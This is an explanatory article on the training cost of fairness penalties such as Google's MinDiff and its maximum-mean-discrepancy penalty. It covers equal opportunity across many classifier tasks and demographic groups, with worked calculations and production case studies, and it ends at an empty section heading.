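# The training cost of fairness penalties across many prediction tasks and demographic groups

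## What does it mean to train a classifier to make equal errors across groups?

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as online comments into acceptable and abusive ones. Developers usually build one with machine learning, by giving a model many examples with known answers and adjusting it until its predictions mostly match. A model that is accurate on average can still make far more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. Researchers in fair classification measure these differences and look for ways to reduce them. One common method adds a term to the training objective that grows when errors fall unevenly across groups. This term adds fairly little computation for a single decision and a single group. But a large system may make hundreds of decisions that affect several groups, and the usual approach then needs a separate term for every combination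 of decision and group.

### A comment filter and its errors

*Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification* (Atwood, Tian and colleagues, 2023) describes a content filter for an online forum. One classifier predicts whether a comment is toxic, another whether it is an insult, and a third whether it attacks someone's identity. The forum hides the comment if any of the three predictions is yes. Each yes-or-no prediction is a *task*, and T is the number of tasks, so here T = 3. Each classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the forum treats a score above a chosen threshold as a yes.

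Comment scoring is now routine. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes one such service, Perspective API from Google's unit Jigsaw, as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

A *group* is a set of people or items that share a demographic attribute, and G is the number of groups. For the filter, one group could be comments that mention Black people, and another could be comments that mention gay people. In other systems, the attribute describes the comment's author. The developer compares each group with a baseline population, often all those outside the group.

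The filter makes a *false positive* when it hides an acceptable comment. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of negative examples that a classifier wrongly marks positive. If 1,000 comments are not insults and the insult classifier marks 20 of them as insults, its FPR is 2%, regardless of how it labels the actual insults.

*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) repeats the usual explanation for why false positive rates differ between groups, which is that toxicity classifiers learn biases from their training data and associate toxicity with the mere mention of certain demographics. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM, used as a hate-speech classifier, had a false positive rate of 10.4% on non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% on those about other groups. Much of that difference came from the make-up of the test.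 Eight of the 13 false positives on statements about Black people were reclaimed slurs, which the test contained only for some groups. When the researchers compared similar sentences that differed only in the identity mentioned, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval from 0.2 to 7.8. The raw gap still reflects real errors, because someone who loses a comment for using a reclaimed slur has lost an acceptable comment, but its size depends heavily on which comments are counted.

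It also depends on who decides that a comment is acceptable. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compares how 16,221 US respondents of different gender, race and sexual orientation judged identical comments, and attributes unequal protection from perceived toxicity to gaps in who does the judging. Most work on fair training, including nearly everything below, treats the raters' judgments as correct.

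### Equal opportunity, for one task and for the whole system

The fairness criterion in this line of work comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They had in mind decisions such as loans, where a yes is good for the applicant, and they asked that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. In technical terms, the true positive rates must be equal. In a comment filter a yes is bad for the author, so the people with a claim to equal treatment are those whose comments are fine. *Equal opportunity* here therefore means equal false positive rates:

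P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0)

Y is the true answer, Ŷ is the prediction, and A indicates group membership. The two versions apply the same idea with the labels swapped, but their shared name causes some confusion. Hardt and colleagues also define a stricter condition, equalized odds, which requires both the true and false positive rates to match across groups.

An older criterion, demographic parity, requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups, whatever the true labels. Hardt and colleagues object that it rules out even a perfect classifier when the groups differ in how often the true label is positive. If comments that mention one group are more often abusive, for example, a perfect filter hides a larger share of them, which violates demographic parity but not equal opportunity.

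Perfect equality is rare, so developers report how far a classifier falls short. They either subtract one group's false positive rate from another's (the FPR gap) or divide one rate by the other (the FPR ratio). The choice matters because the same ratio can correspond to very different gaps. Rates of 0.2% and 0.1% give a ratio of 2 and a gap of 0.001, while rates of 40% and 20% give the same ratio and a gap of 0.2.

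With several classifiers, we must also choose whose errors to equalise. *Task-level fairness* means equal opportunity for each classifier. *System-level fairness* means equal opportunity for the final decision, here whether the forum hides the comment. The following invented example shows that one can hold without the other. It has 1,000 baseline comments and 1,000 comments from a group, none of them toxic, insulting or an identity attack.

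| | Baseline: wrongly flagged, of 1,000 | Group: wrongly flagged, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 30 | 30 |
| Insult | 20 | 20 |
| Identity attack | 10 | 10 |
| Hidden by the filter | 30 | 60 |

Each classifier is fair in that it falsely flags the same share of acceptable comments in the group and the baseline: 3% as toxic, 2% as insults and 1% as identity attacks. Among the baseline's 1,000 acceptable comments, the 20 falsely flagged as insults and the 10 falsely flagged as identity attacks are all among the 30 falsely flagged as toxic, so the filter hides 3% of acceptable comments. In the group, the classifiers err on different comments, so the filter hides 6%.

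*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows that fair decisions can combine into an unfair system, and that components that look unfair can combine into a fair one. For example, a college applicant may care most about whether at least one college admits them, and this "or" of decisions can be unfair even when every college decides fairly. Testing each component alone therefore cannot show whether the whole system is fair. The task and system levels also differ in a smaller way. If a comment is an insult but not an identity attack, its true label is negative for the identity-attack task but not for the system. The table leaves such comments out, but the task-level definition includes them.

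### How training works, and where a correction can enter

A neural network turns a comment into a score using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, developers choose a *loss*, a number that is large when predictions are far from the truth. Yes-or-no tasks usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. For a real insult, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

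Computing the loss over all the data at every step would be slow, so the training program computes it on a small random sample, a *mini-batch* of perhaps 128 examples. It then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and draws the next batch. This repeats thousands of times or more. Anything we want the model to learn therefore has to appear in the loss, and the loss at each step reflects only the examples in that batch.

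Researchers sort fairness methods by when they act, as *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes. Pre-processing methods change the training data, in-processing (or in-training) methods change the learning procedure, and post-processing methods adjust the predictions of a finished model. Hardt and colleagues proposed a post-processing method that applies a separate threshold for each group to the model's existing scores. This leaves training unchanged, but the system needs each person's group at the moment of decision, and many systems don't have that information.

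In-training methods mostly add a *fairness penalty* to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty

The penalty grows with the difference in predictions between the groups, and λ sets its strength. At λ = 0 the penalty has no effect. As λ rises, training allows more ordinary error to make the difference smaller. Training a model at each of many values of λ and plotting accuracy against the remaining difference gives a *trade-off curve*, which shows the best accuracy reachable at each level of fairness. One method beats another if its curve lies higher, which is a stricter test than comparing a single pair of numbers.

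Gradient training can't usefully penalize the FPR gap directly. The gap depends on which comments score above the threshold, and a slight change in the weights usually moves none of them across it, so the gradient is zero. Developers therefore penalize a smooth function of the scores instead. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, describe such substitutes as the dominant approach. They find that whether these substitutes lead to the right decisions depends on whether the smooth loss for accuracy and the smooth loss for fairness fit each other, which can be checked from the slopes of the two functions at zero. Suitable pairs exist among the logistic, hinge and exponential losses. The theory covers penalties that add up example by example. The penalty that matters most below compares whole samples, so the support for it is experimental.

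### The correlation penalty

Google developed its in-training method, MinDiff, in response to a problem in a working product. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that predicts whether an item breaks a product policy, so that the system can act against it. Several human raters scored each item in a small sample, and the model learned to predict their average score. A small number of users had volunteered their demographic details, which the team could use in training and evaluation. Because the team lacked these details for most users, it could not use them as model inputs or set thresholds by group.

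The original model's false positive rate was 5.3 times as high for one group as for everyone outside that group, and 2.18 times as high for a second group, by the same comparison. Neither group is named in the paper. Members of the first group who had followed the policy were over five times as likely as others who had followed it to have action taken against them by mistake.

The team first tried adversarial training, in which a second predictor tries to guess the group from the model's internal representation while the model learns to defeat the guess. It reduced the difference but was unstable. They replaced it with a simpler penalty, the absolute correlation between the model's score and group membership, computed over the truly negative examples in each mini-batch:

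total loss = prediction loss + λ × |Corr(score, membership)|

Correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if acceptable items from the group get higher scores on average than acceptable items outside the group. Taking its absolute value penalizes a difference in either direction.

The paper's step-by-step results start from lower ratios, 2.62 and 1.76, and it does not explain the change from 5.3 and 2.18. The largest single improvement for the first group came from replacing the original linear model with a small neural network, which is not a fairness method. This lowered the ratio from 2.62 to 1.44. Adversarial training then lowered it to 1.04, and the correlation penalty did about as well, at 1.05, with much steadier training.

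For the second group, Beutel and colleagues added another correlation term to the loss, giving it one penalty per group. The second ratio fell to 1.11, but the group's own false positive rate did not fall, so the ratio improved because errors on everyone else rose. The penalty does not prevent this, because making the better-treated population worse off also makes the error rates more equal.

### From correlation to maximum mean discrepancy

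A penalty based on correlation can miss unequal errors. Membership takes only two values, so its correlation with the score is zero whenever the two groups have the same average score, even if their scores are spread differently. Suppose two acceptable baseline comments both score 0.5, and two acceptable comments from the group score 0.4 and 0.6. Both averages are 0.5, so the penalty is zero, but a filter with a threshold of 0.55 hides half of the group's comments and none of the baseline's.

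Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, kept the framework, named it MinDiff, and replaced correlation with *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a statistical measure of how far apart two whole distributions are. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) had developed MMD in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* to decide whether two samples come from the same source. The method searches smooth functions of limited size for the one whose average differs most between the samples. If even that function has equal averages, the distributions are the same, provided the family of functions is suitable, as it is for the Gaussian and Laplace kernels that Prost and colleagues used.

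Nobody has to carry out the search, because it reduces to a formula about pairs. A *kernel* k(x, y) measures how similar two scores are. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / l²)

It equals 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that the length l controls. For m scores x₀ from the baseline and n scores x₁ from the group, the penalty is

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_{0,i},x_{0,j})-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_{0,i},x_{1,j})+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_{1,i},x_{1,j})$$

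That is the average similarity within the baseline, plus the average similarity within the group, minus twice the average similarity across the two. (Strictly speaking this is an estimate of the square of the MMD as Gretton and colleagues define it. The fairness literature tends to drop the distinction.)

For example, suppose a batch contains two acceptable baseline comments with scores 0.1 and 0.2, and two acceptable comments from the group with scores 0.2 and 0.3. With l = 0.1, the value Prost and colleagues used in their experiments, scores 0.1 apart have similarity e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368, and scores 0.2 apart have similarity e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018.

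- Within the baseline, each score pairs with itself and with the other: (1 + 1 + 0.368 + 0.368) / 4 ≈ 0.684.
- Within the group the spacing is the same, so the average is again 0.684.
- Across the two, the four pairs give (0.368 + 0.018 + 1 + 0.368) / 4 ≈ 0.439.

The penalty is 0.684 + 0.684 − 2 × 0.439 ≈ 0.49. If a training step lowers both of the group's scores by 0.05, the penalty drops to about 0.15, and if it lowers them by 0.1, the samples coincide and the penalty is zero. Because the penalty decreases gradually, gradient descent can reduce it even if no comment has crossed the threshold yet.

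The formula also detects the case that correlation missed. For baseline scores of 0.5 and 0.5 and group scores of 0.4 and 0.6, it gives 1 + 0.509 − 2 × 0.368 ≈ 0.77.

If the length l is very small, almost any two scores count as dissimilar. Prost and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply for small l and that values between about 0.1 and 0.5 gave a good balance. They suggest choosing l close to the standard deviation of the model's scores, a rule of thumb drawn from one dataset.

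### What the change of penalty achieved

Prost and colleagues compared the penalties on the Adult dataset, which contains census records of over 40,000 people. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the two groups are men and women. Their network had one hidden layer of 64 units and trained on batches of 256. Without correction, it was 84.5% accurate, with an FPR gap of 0.12. They then varied λ and averaged the results of twenty training runs at each value.

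The penalties behaved similarly for small λ but differed when the fairness requirement was strict. The correlation penalty never brought the gap below 0.02, even when accuracy fell as low as 65%. MMD brought the gap below 0.01 while accuracy stayed above 83%. Gaussian and Laplace kernels gave similar results. The researchers suspect that correlation matches only the mean and variance of the scores and leaves other differences in place. It may match even less than that, since the variances differ in the example above with equal averages.

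The test gives a clean comparison of penalties but little else. A false positive on this data means the model wrongly predicts that someone is a high earner, which does little harm. The records also state everyone's sex, whereas group labels are scarce in real products.

The same paper reports that, for a policy classifier in production, the FPR of the protected group was 5.22 times that of the majority with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD, with no loss of performance on the main task. It gives no ratio for the system without a penalty. Nothing in the paper identifies this system as the one for which Beutel and colleagues report an uncorrected ratio of 5.3, so the similarity between 5.22 and 5.3 doesn't show that the correlation penalty had no effect. The figures do show that MMD did much better than correlation on a live system, though a large disparity remained.

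Prost and Beutel (2020), in *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*, announced a public version of the method and said that Google had launched improvements in several of its content classifiers. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (late 2025) includes MMD among four widely used methods that serve as baselines for a newer penalty.

### Why the penalty needs its own supply of examples

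When the aim is equal false positive rates, both versions of MinDiff compute the penalty only on truly negative examples. For an abuse classifier, these are the acceptable comments, and their scores have to match across groups because only an acceptable comment can be a false positive. A penalty over all comments would push the model towards equal scores even where one group's comments contain more abuse, which is demographic parity again, with the defect that Hardt and colleagues pointed out. The model still learns to detect abusive comments from the ordinary loss. To equalise false negative rates instead, one would compute the penalty on truly positive examples.

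This restriction makes it even harder to get enough examples to compute the penalty. Each batch must contain negative examples from both the group and the baseline, with labels that distinguish them. Group labels are scarce because most users never state their demographics and most comments have not been annotated. Suppose one comment in 500 is both acceptable and known to belong to the group. A random batch of 128 then contains on average a quarter of one such comment, and about 77% of batches contain none, so the penalty cannot be computed for them. In most of the other batches, the penalty depends on a single score from the group. With so few scores, the formula mostly measures chance. Gretton and colleagues note that this estimate is biased upwards, so it tends to be positive even for identical distributions.

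MinDiff's remedy is a separate *data stream* that adds a fixed number of group-labelled examples to every batch. Google distributes the method with TensorFlow, its machine-learning library. In the documentation's worked example, each training step uses 128 ordinary examples plus 32 from each of the two groups. The ordinary examples are used to compute the ordinary loss, and the two sets of 32 are used only to compute the penalty.

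A stream ensures that each batch contains labelled examples, but it cannot create new ones. TensorFlow's *MinDiff Requirements* mentions good past results with 5,000 examples in each of the two sets. The worked example, which uses part of the Adult data and equalises false negative rates, starts with 2,063 high-earning men and 385 high-earning women. Using the full dataset raises the number of women to 1,179. One pass through the 9,768 ordinary examples takes about 76 batches. At 32 women per batch, that requires about 2,400 examples of women, so each woman's data must be used about twice. The guide therefore warns of overfitting, where a model fits its few examples too closely and does worse on new ones.

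The streams also add computing time. The MMD formula takes little of it, since two sets of 32 scores involve a few thousand pairs of single numbers. Most of the added time goes to producing the scores, because every extra example has to pass through the network. For one task and one group, the batch grows by 50%, from 128 examples to 192, and in the standard design each further pair of task and group adds its own streams.

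## Why does the cost of fairness penalties multiply with tasks and groups?

Developers usually extend MinDiff to a larger system by giving every pair of task and group its own penalty, and every penalty its own examples. The number of extra examples in each training step then grows with the number of pairs.

### One penalty for each pair

Atwood and colleagues write the standard design as a single loss:

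$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{m=1}^{G} R_{t,m}$$

Here L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and R with the subscripts t and m is the penalty for task t and group m:

$$R_{t,m} = \mathrm{MMD}\big(\hat{Y}_t \mid Y_t=0,\,G_m=0\,;\;\; \hat{Y}_t \mid Y_t=0,\,G_m=1\big)$$

This is the MMD between two sets of scores for task t, one from outside group m (G_m = 0) and one from inside it (G_m = 1). Both sets come only from examples whose true answer for task t is negative. In their experiment on public comments, Atwood and colleagues used the comment filter's three tasks and four groups (Black, gay or lesbian, female and transgender), so the double sum has twelve penalties.

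A set of examples that suits one penalty may not suit another. The insult penalty for comments about Black people requires comments that mention Black people and are not insults. Some of those comments may be identity attacks, which the identity-attack penalty can't use because flagging them would be correct. Comments that mention only women can serve either penalty only as part of the baseline. The standard design therefore supplies two sets of negative examples for each pair of task and group, one from inside the group and one from outside it.

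Many examples suit several penalties. A comment that is neither toxic nor insulting nor an identity attack is a true negative for all three tasks, and a network that predicts all three produces all three scores in one pass. But the standard design uses only the score for the task whose stream supplied the comment. With 100 tasks, it leaves 99 of every 100 scores unused, and Atwood and colleagues set out to remove this waste.

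### How fast the batch grows

Suppose that each training step uses B ordinary examples, and that each stream adds n more. A pair of task and group has two streams, so it adds 2n examples, and there are T × G pairs:

batch size = B + 2nTG

growth factor = 1 + 2nTG/B

Atwood and colleagues describe the growth as multiplying the batch size by T × G, but the exact factor depends on the size of the streams relative to the ordinary batch. In TensorFlow's worked example, B is 128 and n is 32, so each pair adds half an ordinary batch and the factor is 1 + TG/2. The table applies these batch sizes to three systems, and its figures are calculated, not measured.

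| | 1 task, 1 group | 3 tasks, 4 groups | 100 tasks, 2 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | 1 | 12 | 200 |
| Streams | 2 | 24 | 400 |
| Extra examples per step | 64 | 768 | 12,800 |
| Total examples per step | 192 | 896 | 12,928 |
| Growth factor | 1.5 | 7 | 101 |
| Kernel values per step | 3,072 | 36,864 | 614,400 |

The last column reflects the scale Atwood and colleagues have in mind, which is around 100 tasks. In such a system, one more task adds two pairs and 128 examples per step, as many as the whole ordinary batch. One more group adds 100 pairs and 6,400 examples. The number of examples another group adds therefore depends on how many tasks the system already has.

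Groups can share some of these examples if the developer compares every group with one common population, such as comments that mention none of the groups. Each task then needs G + 1 streams instead of 2G, and the growth factor becomes 1 + nT(G + 1)/B. This is 4.75 instead of 7 for three tasks and four groups, and 76 instead of 101 for 100 tasks and two groups. With many groups, sharing removes nearly half of the extra examples, but their number still grows linearly with both T and G. Sharing also changes the comparison slightly, because each group would otherwise be compared with everyone outside it, and that population differs from group to group.

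All of these factors are for a single network that handles every task. When each task has its own network, for example because different teams own the classifiers, each network processes only the streams for its own task, and its batch grows by a factor of 1 + 2nG/B. With two groups that is a factor of 2, however many tasks there are. The total number of extra examples is still 2nTG, but the developer was already training T networks. So the relative slowdown is worst when the tasks share a network, which is also the arrangement that needs the least computation for ordinary training.

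### Why the examples cost more than the penalties

Most of the added time goes to passing the extra examples through the network, whether there is one pair or many. The code in TensorFlow's *Integrating MinDiff without MinDiffModel* runs the MinDiff examples through the model after the ordinary ones, then works back through the network for both sets to calculate the gradient. An example from a stream therefore takes about as long to process as an ordinary one.

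For two sets of 32 scores, the formula that Prost and colleagues use requires 32² kernel values within each set and 32² between them, only 3,072 in total. BERT, a language model with about 110 million weights, applies most of them to every word of its input, so even a ten-word comment takes several hundred million multiplications. Computing all 614,400 kernel values in the table's last column takes less arithmetic than running BERT on one word.

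The same holds for much smaller models. The network in Atwood and colleagues' comment experiment has 1,000 inputs and one hidden layer of 64 units, or roughly 64,000 weights. Scoring the 64 extra examples for one pair takes about 4 million multiplications, compared with 3,072 kernel values.

Timings of a different method support this estimate. *FairGrad* (2022) describes a method that gives more weight to errors on disadvantaged groups and recalculates the weights at every step, using the scores of the ordinary batch and no extra examples. Training BERT on 200,000 tweets took 2,294 seconds per pass over the data with the method and 2,246 without it, a difference of about 2%. For ResNet18, an image network with 11 million parameters, the times were 31.6 seconds with the method and 31.2 without it.

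*fairret* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) explains why the overhead can be so small. Most of the computation for a gradient goes into working out how each score changes with each weight. If the fairness penalty uses the same examples as the ordinary loss, the two can share that work, and the overhead doesn't depend on how complex the network is. MinDiff loses this saving because the examples in its streams are not in the ordinary batch.

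Separate streams keep the batch small when group labels are scarce. In the earlier case, where one comment in 500 is both acceptable and known to belong to the group, a random batch would need 16,000 comments on average to contain 32 such examples. Two streams supply those 32 and another 32 baseline comments with only 64 comments in total. But with separate streams for each of 248 task-group pairs, the batch grows to 128 + 248 × 64 = 16,000 examples. Beyond that point, if examples for every pair were equally rare, one large random batch would be smaller than the ordinary batch and all the streams together. Comparing many groups on many tasks therefore does not in itself require this growth, which comes from keeping the streams separate.

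A batch seven times as large can slow training by less than a factor of seven, because a graphics processor with spare capacity can process some of the extra examples in parallel. Large models leave the least spare capacity. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues, 2021) points out that limited memory already forces developers to use small batches when they fine-tune models with hundreds of millions of weights. If the enlarged batch doesn't fit, they must process it in pieces or use more machines.

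### Streams to feed and strengths to tune

The work of preparing data also grows with the number of pairs. At the 5,000 examples per set that TensorFlow recommends, 24 streams hold 120,000 examples and 400 streams hold 2 million. There can be far fewer distinct comments, because the same comment may appear in several streams. But the training program must still read, shuffle and deliver examples from 400 streams at every step, and someone has to check that each stream contains the right examples.

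The loss above uses a single strength, λ, for all the penalties, which keeps the search simple but gives every pair the same weight. In Atwood and colleagues' comment experiment, the false positive rates for two groups (Black, and gay or lesbian) were far from the baseline, and reducing the gap lowered accuracy. For the other two groups, the gap was small from the start, and a small λ gave the best results on both measures. A strength that suits the first two groups can therefore be too high for the others. A single λ must also be retuned whenever the system grows, because twelve penalties of similar size together have twelve times the weight of one relative to the ordinary loss.

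Atwood and colleagues note that developers can instead tune the strength of each penalty separately, but that this requires a complex search. With only three candidate values for each of twelve penalties, there are 3¹² = 531,441 combinations. Even a selective search needs many complete training runs, each using the enlarged batch.

If each penalty has its own strength, tuning can add more compute than the extra passes through the network, because tuning multiplies the compute for the whole run.

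### Do smaller fairness batches solve the problem?

A developer could keep every stream but draw fewer examples from each. TensorFlow's guide says that the MinDiff sets don't need the same batch size as the ordinary data and that a smaller one will very likely work just as well. Reducing n from 32 to 8 lowers the growth factor from 7 to 2.5 for three tasks and four groups, and from 101 to 26 for 100 tasks and two groups. Even with one example per stream, the 100-task system's batch is still about four times the original. Keeping it to 1.5 times would require less than one example per stream. A larger ordinary batch also reduces the added computation, because each pass over the data then takes fewer steps. With B = 1,024 and n = 32, the growth factors are 1.75 and 13.5. Both changes slow the growth, but each additional task-group pair still adds computation.

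Smaller samples also increase the upward bias of the MMD estimate. The bias arises because the formula compares each score with itself, and these perfect matches raise the average similarity within each set but not across the sets. If the group and the baseline have identical score distributions, and two independent scores have an average similarity of 0.5, the true difference is zero. With n examples per set, however, the penalty averages 1/n, which is 0.03 for 32 examples, 0.125 for 8 and 0.5 for 2. Training can reduce this false penalty by pushing the scores within each set closer together, without making the groups more equal. Leaving out the self-comparisons removes the bias, but the estimate still depends on very few scores and varies widely from batch to batch.

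Penalties other than MMD have the same problem. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) points out that an unfairness penalty can't be meaningfully estimated from a single example, and proves that its own penalty is biased when computed from a sample. Lowy and colleagues list MinDiff among the methods that have biased mini-batch gradients and no guarantee of converging. Their own method, FERMI, rewrites a different penalty as a sum over individual examples, so the gradient is correct on average at any batch size.

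The effect of small batches varies by method. Lowy and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the Adult census data with batches of 1 to 64, using FERMI and three other methods. With one example per batch, none of the other three did better than a crude baseline that randomly replaces some of the model's answers with the most common answer. With four examples per batch, FERMI nearly matched its results on the full dataset. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) reports a similar pattern for batches of 2 and 8, where most of the other methods did worse than on the full data. *FairGrad*, however, produced fair models trained on celebrity photographs at every batch size from 8 to 2,048, with slightly steadier results for larger batches. None of these comparisons includes MinDiff.

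*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) provides the direct evidence on MinDiff, using two image datasets. Waterbirds has 4,795 training pictures of land birds and water birds, grouped by whether the background shows land or water. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, grouped into men and women, and the task is to recognise blond hair. The aim on both datasets was to equalise false negative rates between the groups. The researchers trained networks of many different widths, with λ at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and compared a standard batch size of 128 with 32 and 8. After training, they set a separate threshold for each group so that the gap in false negative rates was at most 10 percentage points, then measured the remaining error.

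The abstract of the 2022 version describes MinDiff as very sensitive to batch size in networks too small to fit the training data perfectly, and concludes that it requires time-consuming searches for good settings. The abstract of the published version, Veldanda et al. (2023), repeats this. In the 2022 version's detailed results, however, smaller batches lowered the error only for networks close to the size at which they can just fit every training example, which was a width of about 400 on Waterbirds and 11 on CelebA. Clearly smaller and clearly larger networks showed no noticeable benefit.

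These experiments also changed the overall training batch size. They don't show what happens if a developer keeps 128 ordinary examples and takes only 8 from each stream, the change that would save money. It is therefore still unknown how small MinDiff's fairness batches can be before the method stops working.

A more serious concern from the same experiments is that the penalty may do little for large networks. On CelebA, a narrow network (width 5) had a false negative gap of 48.8 percentage points without MinDiff and 37.1 with λ = 1.5, while its overall error rose from 4.7% to 5.5%. For the widest network (width 64), the gap went from 42.5 to 41.6, a change well within the uncertainty, and the error still rose from 5.0% to 5.4%. A network that fits its training data perfectly makes no errors there for either group, so the penalty has almost nothing to correct, even though the network still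 treats the groups unequally on new images. The extra examples then add computation to training without making the model noticeably fairer.

Veldanda and colleagues got better results by preventing the perfect fit. With separate thresholds, the widest network's error was 6.1% using MinDiff alone. Stopping training early, or keeping the ordinary loss from falling below a set level, reduced this to 4.7%. They list no runs that use these measures without MinDiff, so it isn't clear how much the penalty contributed. The best measure also differed between the two datasets, so developers have one more setting to search for. *Correcting Overparameterization Effects in Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, a more recent theoretical analysis, likewise finds that conventional fair training fails on such large models. It proposes changing the equality requirement so that training can deliberately overcorrect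 the bias.

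## When does the added cost stop a production team from using the method?

The added cost matters most in systems that combine many tasks with many groups, and companies rarely publish how many they have of each. In *Fairness On The Ground*, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) describe how a team at Facebook (now Meta) assesses fairness. They note that few companies or governments seem to have put fairness methods into production, or at least that few have been willing to say so.

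### How many tasks and groups occur together

Google's two documented systems each involve only two groups. The policy classifier that Beutel and colleagues corrected made one prediction. The later filter that Atwood and colleagues describe has between 10 and 1,000 rules, with a classifier for each.

*LiFT* (Vasudevan and Kenthapadi, 2020) describes a toolkit that measures fairness as part of the regular training of three models at LinkedIn. Two help keep members safe, and the third ranks results for the jobs service. All three pipelines compared groups by gender (male, female and unknown) and by country, but the paper doesn't give the number of countries.

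The Alan Turing Institute's *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) covers the most groups, with 24 groups and nine tasks. It used invented customers, so it shows what a company wanted to examine, not what it was running in production.

The table shows how much each combination would increase the batch size in the standard design, assuming the batch sizes in TensorFlow's example and one network for all tasks. The last two columns are calculated.

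| System | Tasks | Groups | Task-group pairs | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google policy classifier | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Google filter with many rules | 10 to 1,000 | 2 | 20 to 2,000 | 11 to 1,001 |
| Turing Institute study | 9 | 24 | 216 | 109 |

### Nine labels, nine classifiers

The Turing Institute study came out of a five-day event in May 2024, where researchers worked on a problem from the payments company Mastercard. They had to predict in which of nine industries a cardholder would spend for the first time during the next three months. The data covered a million synthetic customers, with 20 features each. The 24 groups are the combinations of two genders, two age bands and six ethnic categories, excluding unspecified values.

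The researchers first tried exponentiated gradient, which trains a classifier under a stated fairness constraint. They could not apply existing methods of this kind to a classifier with several labels, so they trained a separate classifier for each label. Their uncorrected model, built from XGBoost decision trees, had predicted all nine labels together.

The Alan Turing Institute counts the results for only one label, and the correction achieved little on it. A group failed a test if its result on some measure differed from that of 40-year-old white men by a factor of more than 1.2. Correction reduced the failures from five to four and improved precision, but introduced a new failure in the true positive rate across age groups. The underlying classifiers were also weak, so the study is poor evidence of how well the correction would work on a useful model. The uncorrected model identified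 37% of the people who went on to spend in the industry where it did best, and 0.3% in the industry where it did worst.

The obstacle was that the method accepted only one label at a time, not that training nine classifiers took too long. The same researchers trained a neural network on all nine labels at once, alongside an adversary that tried to guess people's demographics from the network's predictions. They report that strengthening the adversary improved fairness metrics but lowered precision and accuracy. Nine labels therefore don't necessarily require nine training runs, although Google had dropped adversarial training because it was unstable.

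### Rules that fix which groups to compare

Legal rules can specify which groups a team must compare. For automated hiring tools in New York City, the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection requires a bias audit with separate comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The categories mirror those in the federal EEO-1 workforce report, according to the National Law Review. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* lists four racial and ethnic categories as examples. Those four, two sexes, and the eight combinations of them already make 14 categories. The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

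The audit divides each category's selection rate (or scoring rate) by that of the category with the highest rate. This is close to demographic parity, so a tool with equal false positive rates can still score badly. An employer needs a new audit every year, but the audit requires only measurement, not a penalty in the training loss. Measurement takes little compute. In LinkedIn's three pipelines, computing fairness metrics took at most about a tenth of the resources needed to score the test data, and ran several orders of magnitude faster than training.

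A 2022 settlement in a US housing discrimination case led Meta to build its Variance Reduction System, according to *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025). The system now covers ads that advertisers label as housing, employment or credit. It reduces the difference in make-up between the audience eligible for an ad and the people who see it. Guidehouse, the independent reviewer, calculated this difference for each housing ad, separately for sex and for estimated race or ethnicity. Court oversight was due to run through June 2026, according to Next TV's *Meta's Targeted Ad System Now Under Court Oversight*. The target again concerns who receives something, so it gives no reason to equalise false positive rates.

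### Why teams turn to training methods

Teams often turn to training methods, as Google's did, because few users share their demographics and the system doesn't know people's groups when it makes a decision. Bakalar and colleagues say that internet platforms may ask for age and gender but rarely collect or infer race, religion or sexual orientation. Mastercard collects no demographic data on cardholders. The ethnicity field in the study came from an outside supplier, which had estimated it with a model, and about 30% of the values were missing.

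If there are too few labels, however, training methods fail too, whatever the computing budget. Bakalar and colleagues sometimes didn't have enough data even to measure fairness for certain groups. At LinkedIn, one model appeared biased against members of unknown gender in a single country. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi found that almost everyone there was in that category, so the estimates for men and women were based on very few people.

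Changing the training data is another option when groups are unknown at prediction time. Jigsaw added harmless sentences containing words such as "gay" and "Muslim" to the data for its toxicity classifier, and Bakalar and colleagues count this among the approaches with the most practical success. But Beutel and colleagues say it is often unclear how to create such examples for models with more complex inputs. Their own classifier's inputs included signals from other models, which are harder to write by hand than sentences.

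### What makes training methods hard to run

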